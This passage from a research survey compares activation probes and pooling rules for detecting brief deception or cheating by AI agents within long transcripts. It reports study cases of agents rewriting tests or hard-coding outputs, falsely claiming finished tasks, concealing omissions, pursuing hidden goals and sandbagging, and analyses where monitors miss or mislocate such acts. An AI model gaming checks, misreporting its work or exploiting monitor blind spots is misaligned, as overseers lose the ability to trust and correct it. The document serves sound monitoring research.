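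The table gives predictions for the running example. For the mean and for attention with a logit gap of 5, it shows the expected rise in the transcript score. The last column shows how far the highest score in the false report is expected to exceed the highest ordinary score.

| Segment and transcript | Positive fraction | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.016 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
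| 400 in 10,000 | 4% | 0.16 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 40 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.0016 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 400 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.016 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The mean and attention should each perform as well in the last row as in the first, because the positive fraction is the same. If a real probe did worse in the last row, dilution couldn't be the reason. More likely, activations or their scores would be changing in very long texts. The maximum should hardly depend on the fraction. The longer segments would have to be new text, such as a more detailed request or report, because repeating text would bring back the problem with Needle-Repeat.

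Varying the position of the harmful request can show where the signal gets lost. Later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so a request at the start has the same activations whether 100 or 900,000 tokens follow it. Any failure that appears when text is added after the request must come from pooling. If the request comes last, the preceding text may also have changed its activations. Kramár and colleagues tested three positions, including these two, but report only a combined rate, so the positions can't be compared.

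This property also saves computation. If the segment stays near the start, a tester can run the language model once over a million-token transcript and reuse the token scores for every shorter version by stopping the pooling earlier. With stored activations, the tester can also compare many pooling rules without running the model again.

Detectors need separate tests on segments in the middle of a transcript. For harmful user requests in *LongGuard*, the guardrails did better when the request was at either end than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 250 words to 30.9 at 16,000. The middle is also a more realistic position for the segment when an agent works for hours and misreports one step.

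The type of filler affects detection in ways that are hard to predict. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails caught slightly more unsafe texts when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful text than when it was random Wikipedia passages. They had expected the opposite. When they tested six guardrails in different domains, detection fell by 41 points in ordinary conversations, 35 in code and 33 in Chinese text. Tests of probes should include harmless filler full of alarming words, because when a probe's score is the maximum over all tokens, the filler's highest-scoring tokens cause the false alarms.

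Each harmful transcript also needs a harmless counterpart of the same length, with the same filler and a harmless request in the same position. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a version of this for conversations in which an assistant pursues a hidden goal. It made the controls by cutting the original conversation off before any deception and generating an honest continuation, so that the honest and deceptive conversations matched in length and structure. Without this matching, a probe can appear to detect deception when it is only picking out longer or more awkward conversations.

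For each input length, the results should include the AUROC and two true-positive rates, one with the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate on short texts and one with it set to give that rate on texts of that length. If only the first true-positive rate is poor, the operator can fix the detector by changing the threshold. If both are poor, the probe or its pooling rule needs to change. These measurements require many more long harmless transcripts than the 812 that Kramár and colleagues used.

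### Pasted requests and a model's own lies

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on users' requests rather than on the model's own behavior. A request for malware is harmful wherever it appears, and much of the evidence is in its wording. The payment agent's false report looks like thousands of honest ones, so its wording doesn't reveal that it is false. Success at finding pasted requests shows that a probe's pooling rule can preserve a strong local signal in a long input, but not that a brief lie produces such a signal.

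An experimenter could paste the false report into a run instead. Given the same preceding text, a model computes the same activations for a sentence whether it wrote the sentence or someone inserted it, apart from small numerical differences. But the model might never have written the pasted lie at that point. A real lie often follows some lead-up, such as a failed attempt or reasoning about what the user will check, and a pasted lie may lack this. A pasted lie may also be unexpected given the text before it, and a probe could learn to detect that instead of deception.

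Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much the original context matters. They gave four open models moral questions with a hint about the answer the user wanted, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the model's choice. The monitors were small add-ons to the same models, and the add-ons became active only after the conversation. Some monitors used the original conversation, and others used an altered version.

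| Version of the conversation | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words, different chat formatting | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.87–0.91 |

Across these questions and a second task with coding agents, the original scored at most 0.014 higher than the best altered version. This suggests that replayed text can preserve most of the signal. But the answers were single tokens in short exchanges without visible reasoning. Each monitor was also trained and tested on the same kind of conversation, so the results don't show that a probe trained on pasted lies would recognise lies that a model generated itself.

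A probe may be able to detect a falsehood from the activations of a model that didn't write it. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed runs by Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. GLM had no intention to deceive in these runs, so the probe must have relied on what GLM could infer from the transcript.

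For lies that the transcript can expose, a paired test would be much closer to the running example than a pasted cyberattack is. In one version, the agent runs the full test suite and it passes, while in the other the agent never runs it. Both versions then contain the same 40-token report, so a probe that responds only to the report's wording can't distinguish them. The tester can increase the distance between the test run and the report to see when the evidence is no longer detectable. The tokens just before the report would need to be the same in both versions, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting a recent test log.

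Pasting can't produce a lie about something like a model's hidden goal or deliberate underperformance, because the model must first have something to hide. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues used models with hidden behaviours, including deliberate underperformance in mathematics. They counted a transcript as deceptive only if one judge found the behaviour in the model's earlier answer, another judged its later denial to be a lie, and a monitor of the model's reasoning flagged the denial. Adding honest turns before and after the denial would make this a test of brief deception in a long transcript, but any turns added before the denial could change it, so the judges would have to check it again.

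## Evidence from reasoning traces and agent runs

In the million-token tests, researchers chose the position and length of the harmful request. They can't control either when the model itself produces the misbehaviour, and those test runs are far shorter. Six studies from 2026 tried probes on agent runs or on the reasoning that models write before they answer.

### A coding agent that cheats on its tests

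Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve competition programming problems. It had up to three turns per problem, with at most 600 tokens in each. It wrote complete files every turn and saw the test results between turns. In some runs it could also rewrite the test file, while in others that file was read-only. Its instructions were to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs directly would count as success.

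The detectors' training set has 133,009 runs on 375 problems, and the test set has 40,552 runs on 315 other problems. The agent took a shortcut in about a fifth of the runs in the test set. When the tests were read-only, the agent took shortcuts in 22% of runs with explicit permission and 0.9% without it. When the agent could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference.

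### Labelling attempts instead of successes

Jiang and colleagues gave each run two labels to separate attempts to cheat from successful cheating. The attempt label is positive if the final files contain a tampered test, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible inputs or some other way around the evaluation. The success label also requires the code to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. If an agent deletes one failing test but another visible test still fails, the run is positive for attempt and negative for success.

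In the training runs with editable tests, 11,003 attempts produced 294 successes. A detector trained on success labels therefore receives more than 97% of the attempts as negative examples. This breaks the standard multiple-instance assumption, because the negative transcripts contain many instances of the behaviour the detector should find.

The table shows how well detectors ranked attempts above honest runs when the tests were editable. Here and below, AUROCs compare runs on the same programming problem. The "fixed readouts" are an ensemble of logistic regressions on averaged and last-token activations from 22 layers. The follow-up probe reads the activations after the model has processed the final files, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes".

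| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-eight mean | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Fixed readouts | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.990 | 0.149 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |

Three of the four success-trained detectors usually ranked honest runs as more suspicious than attempts to cheat. This may be because nearly all the successes in the full training set came from read-only runs, which left few examples of successful test tampering. Jiang and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation by training only on editable-test runs, with 294 positives under each label. An activation detector scored 0.94 when trained on attempt labels and 0.44 when trained on success labels.

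The detector trained on successes distinguished successful shortcuts from honest passes (0.85), but not failed attempts from honest failures (0.47). It had apparently learned something about whether the code would pass. A detector trained only to predict a pass scored 0.98 on that task and 0.35 at ranking attempts.

The choice of label matters less when the tests are read-only, because most shortcuts succeed there. The top-eight mean scored 0.997 with either label.

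Labels that miss attempts can do similar damage. An early version of the attempt labels used a screening rule that skipped runs with very short solutions, so it missed many runs in which the agent emptied the test file and wrote no solution. When the judge later examined all 4,292 runs of this kind, it found shortcuts in 95.5%. The fixed readouts trained on the early labels had learned to score such runs as less suspicious than honest failures, with an AUROC of only 0.16, while the top-eight mean reached 0.80. Success labels also damaged the top-eight mean the least, perhaps because its highest-scoring tokens depend more on the edit itself than on how the whole turn is going.

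### Pooling rules on the same problem

Jiang and colleagues trained five pooling rules on the same activations from layers 18 and 24. The table also includes the fixed readouts and the available results for a second agent, Llama 3.1 8B, which could always edit the tests.

| Pooling rule | Qwen, all runs | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Cross-validation | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-eight mean | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.920 |
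| Rolling-window maximum | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.894 |
| Attention | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.939 |
| Mean | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.997 | 0.975 | – |
| Last token | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.974 | – |
| Fixed readouts | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 | – | – |

The cross-validation figures come from training problems that each probe had not seen. Jiang and colleagues used these figures to choose the top-eight mean before looking at the test results.

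The differences on Qwen are too small to support a firm ranking. Attention averaged 0.985 over five random seeds, 0.002 below the top-eight mean. The fixed readouts scored 0.974 with 88 classifiers, chosen over 44 because of a cross-validation advantage of less than 0.0001. With 44, they would have scored 0.989 on the test runs, higher than every rule in the table. Errors in the unjudged labels alone could change the gaps between detectors by up to 0.006.

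All the rules do well on read-only tests, where 93% of the cheating solutions include a comment naming the shortcut. On Llama, attention scores 0.019 higher than the top-eight mean. Nearly all of Llama's shortcuts are test edits, and many are rewrites that reached the 600-token limit. If such a rewrite fills the turn, a rule that can use hundreds of tokens may have an advantage over one that uses eight. But that doesn't explain why the rolling-window maximum, which averages 32 tokens, did worst.

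The ranking of the methods changes again under a strict threshold. When a single threshold for all problems was set to give a 0.1% false-positive rate, the fixed readouts detected 82.5% of shortcuts, the top-eight mean 79.1% and attention 67.5%. At a 1% false-positive rate, all three detected 92% or 93%.

The pooling rule made the biggest difference when the type of cheating changed between training and evaluation. Jiang and colleagues trained probes only on editable-test runs, where cheating mostly means changing the tests, and evaluated them on read-only runs, where it mostly means hard-coding answers. The top-eight mean scored 0.959, the plain mean 0.785, the rolling-window maximum 0.770, attention 0.671 and the last token 0.592. Attention may have scored poorly because its learned weights have to transfer as well as its token scores. If the weights favour edited tests, a hard-coded answer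 can get a high token score and still add little to the run's score. Once the training data included both kinds of cheating, every rule scored at least 0.995 on the read-only runs.

### Six hundred tokens and a few simple features

The detectors pool only the agent's final turn, which limits dilution. If the running example's 40-token report were part of a 600-token turn, it would raise the mean score by 0.27 instead of 0.016, and plain averaging would have an AUROC of about 0.83. A learned attention probe with a logit gap of 5 would give the report 91% of the weight.

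Many of the shortcuts probably take up much more of the turn than that. When the tests were editable, cheating turns tended to be short. Ranking runs by the length of the final turn, with the shortest as most suspicious, gives an AUROC of 0.78 without any activations.

A detector that examines only the final files does about as well as the best activation probe. Jiang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 22 features, such as the number of test cases removed and the share of expected outputs that appear literally in the code, and it scored 0.985. The comparison somewhat favours these features, because the judge who labelled the runs also saw how the old and new tests differed.

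Activations still improved detection on Qwen. Summing the file features' score with three activation scores gave an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99.3% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 74.6% for the file features alone and 92.0% for the top-eight mean alone. On Llama, the file features alone scored 0.995 and the combination 0.987. Checking only whether the agent had edited the test file gave 0.942, slightly better than any activation probe. File features would not help with the payment program, where the lie is in a message to the user and the code may contain no deception.

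### Scoring an unfinished turn

A probe can also score a turn while the agent is still writing it, before any final files exist to inspect. Jiang and colleagues cut off completed turns at various points and applied the same detectors without retraining. In this setup, the follow-up question comes after the whole conversation so far.

| Share of final turn seen | Top-eight mean | Attention | Fixed readouts | Follow-up probe |
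|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.650 | 0.768 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.707 | 0.798 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.840 | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.948 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

As expected, the top-eight mean is more robust to early stopping than the fixed readouts. Once eight strong tokens have appeared, stopping early doesn't remove them, whereas the last token and the average keep changing with each step.

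These figures don't show how far in advance the detector could flag a shortcut, because Jiang and colleagues didn't mark where in the turn the shortcut begins. At 10%, the detector has seen at most 60 tokens of the final turn, though those tokens' activations also reflect earlier turns. Its AUROC at that point is 0.887 with editable tests but only 0.623 with read-only ones. An agent that starts its answer by opening the test file may already have revealed the shortcut by then, while a hard-coded output can come much later.

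### The highest score in a whole agent run

*AgentDecept* covers longer runs and a kind of lie much closer to the false test report. Agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under pressures such as a broken tool or a notice from a supposed superior. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The runs averaged 16 turns, with a limit of 60.

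A judge compared the agents' reports with what the agents had seen and done, and marked the turn containing each misleading report and the type of deception. The researchers trained separate logistic regressions for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, adding synthetic dialogues because real examples of the last two were scarce. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote.

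The false-claim probe caught 7 of 37 false-claim runs (18.9%) at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and all 37 at a threshold that flagged 5%. But a single flagged turn flags the whole run. If turns were independent, a neutral run of 16 turns would raise a false alarm 15% of the time at the 1% setting and 56% at the 5% setting. Correlation between turns would lower both figures.

Adding the other two probes lowered the detection rate. The combined detector, which fires when any of the three probes crosses its threshold, caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% setting, compared with 56.8% for the false-claim probe alone. Only two more runs counted as positive, so nearly all the loss must come from stricter thresholds. The thresholds are stricter because the three probes share the permitted false alarms, as several window widths would.

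Taking the maximum probe score over tokens is also poorly suited to detecting concealment, because a report can omit something important while every statement in it is true. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added some songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals that the user had also asked for, and reported only the additions. To detect this, the probe would need an activation that reflects the omission, and the test has too few examples to show whether one exists.

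### Signals from before the lie

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for signs of deception in an agent's activations before it deceived. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't properly complete, for instance because a file was missing or a download tool was broken. The agent could admit this or fake a result. In each run, which could last up to 30 turns, they identified the first step that revealed which it would do and used only the activations from earlier steps.

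The method averaged the activations over the tokens the agent wrote in each step, then averaged those step averages over the whole run. It used a learned similarity measure to compare the result with stored averages from honest and deceptive training runs. The training set had 1,500 runs and the test set had 500. Half the runs in each set were deceptive.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 when it used every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 without the last seven of those steps. The two figures probably cover different runs, because a run with fewer than eight earlier steps has nothing left to average after the removal. The average AUROC of eight such detectors rose from 0.512 after the first step of a run to 0.800 after the tenth.

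The pooled text contains no deceptive acts, so these results don't show whether a probe can find a brief lie. They show that the ordinary steps of deceptive runs can differ from those of honest runs. The difference might be an early inclination to deceive or a circumstance that makes deception more likely, such as a longer string of failures. A probe trained on transcript labels could rely on either instead of recognising lies, as with the failed-debugging clue in the running example. Li and colleagues added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the model's activations during runs that the detector had flagged. Of 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. The direction therefore affects behaviour, though it could work just by making the agent more willing to give up and admit failure.

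Averaging in two stages also gives more weight to a short message that forms its own step. Suppose the payment program's run has 25 steps and the 40-token report is one of them. The report then gets 4% of the weight instead of 0.4%, and raises the mean score by 0.16 instead of 0.016. If the variation between ordinary runs stayed the same, the AUROC would rise from 0.52 to about 0.71. A false sentence inside a long step would gain much less weight.

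### One question after every step

Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question after each tool call and probe the activations there, which avoids pooling over the run. They tested this on 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two sets of tasks in which some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 for individual steps, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps in runs by Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor based on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the ordinary steps in the test runs, so an operator who had to set it in advance might get a different false-positive rate.

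In BashArena, a general question produced false alarms on long runs, so the researchers instead asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" Operators don't usually know what form misbehaviour will take, so they may not always be able to ask such a specific question.

They also tested for deception that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript. In one test, they kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it switch its answer. Their most complex probe was nearly perfect at spotting the switches on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. A much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer yes or no to a follow-up question, was also nearly perfect on these models. In another test, probes scored at least 0.98 at separating truthful from false answers about Chinese politics on every model but the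 smallest.

The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it learned to deny. The probe had to separate false denials of that goal from true denials of other goals. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. That last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance, so the model's activations may not have represented the habit without one. In all these tests, the possible lie is in a short exchange, close to where the probe reads. The results show that activations can reveal unspoken deception, but not that a probe could find it in the middle of a long run.

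### Pooling over a model's reasoning

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling rules on written reasoning. Its probes read the activations on a user's prompt and the model's reasoning, and predict whether the reply will be harmful. The tests covered seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and four kinds of training data. Across the 28 combinations, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for the mean and 0.925 for the maximum.

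The last token's poor result is partly due to the training data. Some probes were trained on existing harmful and harmless texts, and others on the models' own reasoning. The latter averaged 0.855 with the last token, 0.954 with the mean and 0.960 with the maximum. The maximum isn't always better than the mean. On the two Gemma models, with training texts placed in a question template, the mean scored 0.953 and 0.903, while the maximum scored 0.862 and 0.817.

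The maximum here applies to each learned feature separately, before the final score. To follow the score as the reasoning unfolds, Chrabąszcz and colleagues keep a running maximum for every feature:

z_t = max(z_1, …, z_t), taken separately for each feature

The right-hand side contains the features of the individual tokens. Each feature's running maximum can only rise, but the final score can still fall if some features count against harmfulness. The final score is therefore more flexible than a running maximum of the scores themselves, which can never fall. It is also much steadier than a single-token score, which changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

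The researchers then trained a second classifier on the shape of this curve. The original probe had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In those 34, the second classifier raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. Some of that gain may have little to do with timing. On one dataset, training the second classifier on similar data raised the AUROC for Gemma-4-12B from 0.307 to 0.933, but reversing the original probe's ranking would have given 0.693.

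The most useful features were the score curve's final value and the ratio of that value to the peak. This makes sense because a model may reason about a harmful request and then refuse it. A rule that uses only the highest score would not distinguish that case from one where the model complies. Performance on harmful replies improved gradually as the probe saw more of the reasoning, so the evidence doesn't seem to be confined to one short passage. When the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful, the pooled probe and the second classifier each detected only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate.

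In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) combined token scores only by averaging them. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained classifiers to predict which version had produced each token's activation. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over the reasoning, or over the whole answer if there is no reasoning, and then over four layers.

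The classifier's training data gives the same label to every token that a model writes, whether or not the answer contains a hack, so the classifier may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. They tested it on model versions it hadn't seen, which were trained on a mixture of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.95 for direct answers without reasoning.

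In reasoning of about 64 to 512 tokens, the signal was strongest early for Llama and towards the end for Qwen. If only the last 64 of 512 tokens showed the signal, averaging over all 512 would keep an eighth of its strength. Using a maximum or a window might work better on Qwen, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

### Which results bear on brief segments

| Study | Label used in training | Length of text | Pooling rules compared | Positive fraction measured? |
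|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Whole run | Up to 600 tokens in the scored turn | Mean, last token, attention, top-eight mean, rolling-window maximum | No |
| *AgentDecept* | Misleading report | Up to 60 turns | Maximum only | No, but the judge marks the turn |
| Li and colleagues | Whole run | Up to 30 turns | Mean only | No, and the lie itself is left out |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Whole transcript | Full agent runs, probed one step at a time | Last token and multi-token probes on the follow-up | No, but a judge labels each step |
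| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Whole text or reply | Full reasoning trace | Last token, mean, maximum | No |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Version of the model | Up to about 512 tokens of reasoning | Mean only | No |

None of these studies varies the length of the misbehaviour while keeping the rest of the run the same, so none can give a detection rate for a 40-token lie. *AgentDecept* comes closest, because its lies are statements in reports at the end of real work and its score depends on the single highest-scoring token. But it has only 37 runs with false claims and doesn't compare this pooling rule with any other.

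Hollinsworth and colleagues test step by step whether a probe can judge a small part of a run. But they label every step after the hidden task begins as positive, so a detector can score well while missing the step where the task starts. The other results show that detection works on average, over text that may contain evidence throughout. In BAITBENCH, the steps cited by judges covered a median of 31.2% of a run, which suggests that such spread-out evidence is common in at least some kinds of reward hacking.

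The runs that Jiang and colleagues released could be used to answer part of the question with little work. The agent writes out complete files, so the shortcut may occupy only a few of the turn's 600 tokens when the agent changes one expected value in a test, but most of the turn when it rewrites every test. Comparing the old and new test files would locate the changed lines in many of these runs. One could then group the runs by the share of tokens in those lines and check whether the mean performs worse than the top-eight mean as that share shrinks.

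## Locating the segment and reviewing the alarm

A probe can flag the payment program's transcript and still give its highest scores to honest text. In nearly all the tests so far, that would count as a success. But a reviewer who opened the transcript at the highest-scoring tokens would find nothing wrong there and might dismiss the alarm.

### Right transcript, wrong passage

This can happen when the probe has learned a cue that merely accompanies deception, such as failed debugging. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) checked eight existing linear probes for such cues, and every probe failed at least one of three tests. Each test sets truth against a suspected cue. In one, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience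 to instructions will rate the correct answer as the lie. The other tests set truth against how likely the model is to give an answer, and against the private beliefs of a character it is playing.

These exchanges were short, so they don't measure how well the probe locates a segment. In a long run, a probe of this kind would mark the places where the agent departs from an instruction, whether or not the agent is lying. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that their baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation.

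The probe can also detect a real lie but give its highest score to the wrong tokens. For example, the agent's sign-off may score higher than the false report itself because the activations at the sign-off still carry information about the report. A reviewer can test for this by deleting the report, running the model again and checking whether the sign-off's score falls. A fall would suggest that the probe was responding to the lie.

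### Attention weight is not contribution

In an attention probe, a token's weight shows only how much its score counts, and that score may be low or even negative. The weights are therefore an incomplete explanation of an alarm, although Ilse and colleagues present attention weights as a way to find a bag's key instances. The following example uses invented numbers and treats each passage as a single item.

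| Passage | Weight | Score | Weight × score | Fall in transcript score if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| False report | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Honest comment with "bypass" | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sign-off | 0.20 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

The transcript score is 0.80. A heat map of weight times score would highlight the false report, whereas the weights alone would highlight the user's request and the scores alone would highlight the comment.

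Even the product isn't fully reliable. Because the weights sum to 1, adding 2 to every score and 2 to the threshold changes no decision. But the request's contribution would rise from 0 to 1.20 and overtake the report's, which would be 0.90. The last column avoids this problem. For a passage with weight a and score v in a transcript with score S, leaving it out and rescaling the other weights lowers the transcript score by

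a(v − S) / (1 − a)

This depends on the passage's score minus the transcript's, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. It still removes the passage only from the pooling step, and later activations still contain traces of the report.

Most of the evidence on whether attention weights find the right instances comes from medical imaging. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) concludes that they usually do, but that some individual models classify well while their attention maps are misleading. These failures can't be detected from the classification results. Averaging the attention weights of several models helps only sometimes. *Probabilistic Attention based on Gaussian Processes for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) shows a tissue image that its model graded correctly even though the attention missed part of the cancer.

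*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) tested attention on three sets of CT scans totalling more than 4 million slices. Attention learned only from labels for whole scans could not beat a simple baseline at locating the abnormal slices. Encouraging the attention weights to form a bell curve over neighbouring slices fixed this. A bell curve makes sense for a lesion that spans adjacent slices, and perhaps for one continuous false report, but not for an attack in scattered pieces.

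### Measuring localisation

The *token-level AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen token from a positive segment scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary token. Its value depends on where the ordinary tokens come from. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) computes it both over a whole dataset and within each response, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a probe gives every token of a deceptive transcript a score of 1 and every token of an ordinary one a score of 0. These scores don't show where the lie is, so the AUROC within each deceptive transcript is 0.5. But the AUROC is 0.95 when computed over the pooled tokens of one deceptive and ten ordinary transcripts of the running example's length.

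A high AUROC within transcripts can also be misleading when the segment is brief. At an AUROC of 0.99, about 100 honest tokens still rank above each token in the 40-token report, on average.

*Span overlap* compares the tokens a detector marks with those an annotator marked. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) joins consecutive flagged tokens into spans and uses the usual definitions:

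precision = marked tokens that are positive / all marked tokens

recall = marked tokens that are positive / all positive tokens

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector marks 100 tokens and 30 of them lie in the false report, its precision is 30%, its recall 75% and its F1 0.43. Marking the entire transcript would give an F1 of only 0.008. In BAITBENCH, the median share of a run that judges cited was 31.2%. If that share of the tokens were positive, marking everything would give an F1 of 0.48. An F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the positive fraction, or at least the score for marking everything.

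*Delay from onset* is the number of tokens or steps from the start of the misbehaviour to the alarm. Missed runs have no delay, so delay should be reported with the detection rate. Otherwise, a detector that catches only blatant cases could look very fast. An alarm before the onset has a negative delay, and may be either a useful warning or a false alarm that happened to occur in a run with misbehaviour.

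Pooling can also add delay. In the running example, a 40-token rolling average would be expected to cross a threshold of 2 only after 20 tokens of the false report.

Hollinsworth and colleagues define the onset as the agent's first step towards its hidden task. They show one run in which the probe's score crosses its threshold at that step, but a single run doesn't establish a typical delay. They ask their follow-up question after each tool call, so the first harmful command has already run by then. The unfinished-turn test by Jiang and colleagues measures how much of a turn the detector has seen, not the delay after onset.

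### When the probe fires on a confession

The deception probe from Apollo Research sometimes gave high scores to honest confessions. Apollo scored single responses, and an honest confession is an honest response, so these were false positives in its tests. In a monitor that scores whole transcripts, the same high score would be a localisation error, because it would correctly flag a transcript that contains deception but point to the wrong place in it.

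That mistake may be fairly harmless for a reviewer, since a confession usually explains what the lie was. It is worse if the alarm stops the agent automatically, because the system would let the lie through and then interrupt the confession.

Transcript labels can't easily correct the error. A genuine confession normally comes after the deception it admits, and any transcript that contains both is positive. Correctly labelled negative transcripts therefore contain no such confessions, so training has no examples that would lower the confessions' scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem because their labels depend only on the final reply. Their training data includes conversations labelled honest in which the assistant lies and then truthfully admits it. Developers who want a probe to find the lie rather than the confession could use the same kind of example.

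### Where the model becomes likely to deceive

All the measures above need an annotator to say where the misbehaviour is. For deception there is a second candidate, the point in the reasoning after which the model will probably deceive. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, find it by resampling. They cut a reasoning trace off after sentence k, have the model continue from there 50 times, and record the share of continuations that end in deception, p(k). The effect of sentence k is then

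Δ_k = p(k) − p(k−1)

They call a sentence a deceptive *commitment juncture* if Δ_k is above 0.3, and an honest one if it is below −0.3. With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most about 0.07 for p(k) and 0.10 for Δ_k, so the cut-off is roughly three standard errors from zero.

To save computation, the method doesn't test every sentence. A binary search finds an early prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive, and eight further rounds narrow down the interval where the deceptive share jumps most. In a check on 100 traces, using 50 continuations instead of 100 placed a large jump within one sentence of the same position 94.4% of the time. This somewhat overstates the accuracy, because the 50 were drawn from the same 100.

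The method needs a way to label millions of continuations automatically. Merrill and Srivastava therefore built five environments in which the rules decide what is deceptive:

| Environment | The model's role | Deceptive act |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Card player | Claiming a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
| Maze Guide | Guide paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
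| Investment Advisor | Adviser on commission | Recommending the worst product, which pays the highest commission |
| Car Sales | Seller who knows the defects | Concealing or playing down a defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Job candidate | Inventing a better offer from elsewhere |

None of the prompts instruct the model to deceive, though the incentives favour deception and some prompts list the deceptive act among the permitted actions. The rules also don't distinguish deception from incompetence, so a maze guide that misreads the map is labelled a liar.

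The researchers collected 100,000 traces, half of them deceptive, from four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, and in three of the four models most deceptive traces had none. In those traces, the probability of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start. Junctures came, on average, 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

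Five crowdworkers per trace marked the sentence at which the decision became clear. About a third of their responses were "no clear decision yet", but when the majority chose a sentence, it matched the detected one 96.8% of the time.

Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers on four environments to recognise a deceptive juncture from the text so far, and tested them on the fifth.

| Features | AUROC on the unseen environment, range over four models |
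|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| Words in the whole prefix | 0.470–0.530 |
| Last token's final-layer activation | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention patterns inside the model | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activation | 0.701–0.755 |

Vocabulary didn't transfer at all, which is unsurprising when one environment is about playing cards and another about oil leaks. The attention patterns that transferred best were how strongly the latest token attends to its own sentence compared with earlier text, and how this changes from one sentence to the next. The concentration of attention mattered less.

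Attention patterns beat activations on three of the four models, but the comparison used only the final layer, and a middle layer might have done better. None of these classifiers could locate a juncture on its own. At an AUROC of 0.755, about 12 of 50 other sentences would rank above the juncture.

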